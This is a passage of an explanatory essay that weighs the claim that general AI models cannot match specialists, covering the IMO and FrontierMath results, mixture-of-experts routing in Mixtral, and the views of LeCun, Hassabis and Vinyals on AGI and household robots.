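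In mathematics, general models have overtaken specialists. In 2024 DeepMind entered two specialist systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, in the International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. A year later, a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini, with extra training in mathematical reasoning, scored 35 points on a new set of problems. It read them in ordinary language and worked within the normal time limit.

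OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra, a general model, set new records on a range of mathematics and science tests. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that in September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated.

Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that specialists improve too, and that further training could turn each new general model into an even better specialist. That is often true, but such a specialist gets most of its ability from general training, so it is an odd example of why avoiding generality helps. Its makers also have to repeat the work whenever a better general model comes out, or fall behind.

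### Does internal specialization concede the point?

Goldfeder and colleagues say a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry won't match a protein specialist "unless it internally recovers specialization", for example by sending different tasks to different parts of itself. Many large models already do something like this. In a design called a mixture of experts, a small component called a router picks a few of the model's many sub-networks to process each token and leaves the rest idle.

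These "experts" don't usually specialize in a subject. When Mistral AI examined which ones its Mixtral model used for texts on biology, philosophy and mathematics, it found no obvious pattern by topic. In the typical design, every token also passes through parts of the network that all tasks share. Calling such a model a collection of specialists therefore exaggerates how specialized its parts are.

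The exception for models that specialize internally also makes the claim nearly impossible to refute. If a general model loses to a specialist, that counts as evidence for specialization, and if it wins, it is assumed to have specialized internally. The exception also allows a single AI to do both jobs as long as its parts divide the work, which reduces the claim to advice about how to build that AI.

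Goldfeder and colleagues describe the brain as "not a monolith, but a system of systems". If a machine can be broad because its parts specialize, then so can a person, which weakens the argument that human intelligence is not general.

There is still a good practical case for specialists. A laundry robot doesn't need to know anything about proteins, and a small model costs less to run and can react faster. Goldfeder and colleagues say that generality isn't bad, and recommend combining strong specialists where a job needs several of them. This is sensible engineering advice, but the evidence doesn't support their stronger statement that "generality is intractable".

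### Cars, household robots and cats

In July 2026 LeCun had an exchange with Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at his university and one of Goldblum's co-authors. Wilson said that AI already beats most people at most problems a person could solve on paper. LeCun replied by pointing to self-driving cars, household robots and cats.

Driving and housework aren't problems on paper, so these examples don't contradict Wilson, but they do show how much he left out. LeCun had made a similar point at Davos, saying that AI systems can pass the bar exam and write code, but that there were still no domestic robots or "level-five" self-driving cars, which could drive anywhere a person could. Waymo has carried passengers without a driver in parts of Phoenix since 2020 and later expanded to other American cities, but its cars operate only within set areas. In October 2025 the company 1X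 began taking orders for a humanoid household robot called NEO, and planned to have people control it remotely during chores it hadn't learned.

The gap fits Moravec's paradox, but it doesn't show that language models are useless for physical work. In 2023 Google DeepMind took a model that had learned from text and images on the web and trained it to control a robot arm. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier model trained only on robot data. The newer model was also far larger, and moving objects around a table is much easier than running a household. LeCun could also say that a model trained on images and actions is no longer just a language model, and that he has always wanted AI to learn from more than text.

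The cat is a good example for LeCun because it moves through a cluttered room with ease and is much more specialized than a person. It shows that an animal can be very capable in the physical world without a broad mind, but not that a machine has to be narrow to do the same. LeCun's two complaints about AI are also in some tension. He faults LLMs for handling exams and code but not housework, while the paper he co-wrote advises against building one system for everything. He can hold both views if he objects only to calling LLMs human-level, since matching people requires both kinds of skill.

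### What Hassabis said in 2026

Hassabis raised his standard for AGI at Davos. He had earlier asked for a system that could do "pretty much any" human mental task, but Kahn quotes him as now requiring all human cognitive abilities, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. No single person would meet this standard, even though Hassabis had called human brains "extremely general" a month before. He could reconcile the two statements by saying that the earlier one was about what a brain could learn, and the one at Davos was about what a finished system should be able to do.

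Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade and thought it might need one or two more breakthroughs. According to Kahn, Hassabis listed the main gaps as learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. LeCun would agree with much of that list. Hassabis's estimate of five to ten years matched LeCun's optimistic one, although they disagree about whether "general" is the right word for the result.

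Hassabis sounded more excited later in the year, when he said at Google's I/O conference that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity" and that AGI was possible within five years, The Decoder reported in *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. "Singularity" usually means a point after which AI transforms the world faster than anyone can predict. The same article covered a post in which LeCun argued that current LLMs aren't intelligent, because intelligence shows in how you handle new problems without prior training. He cited a saying based on the psychologist Jean Piaget's work, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know".

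Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on Gemini, took a position between the two. He said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, but that they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.
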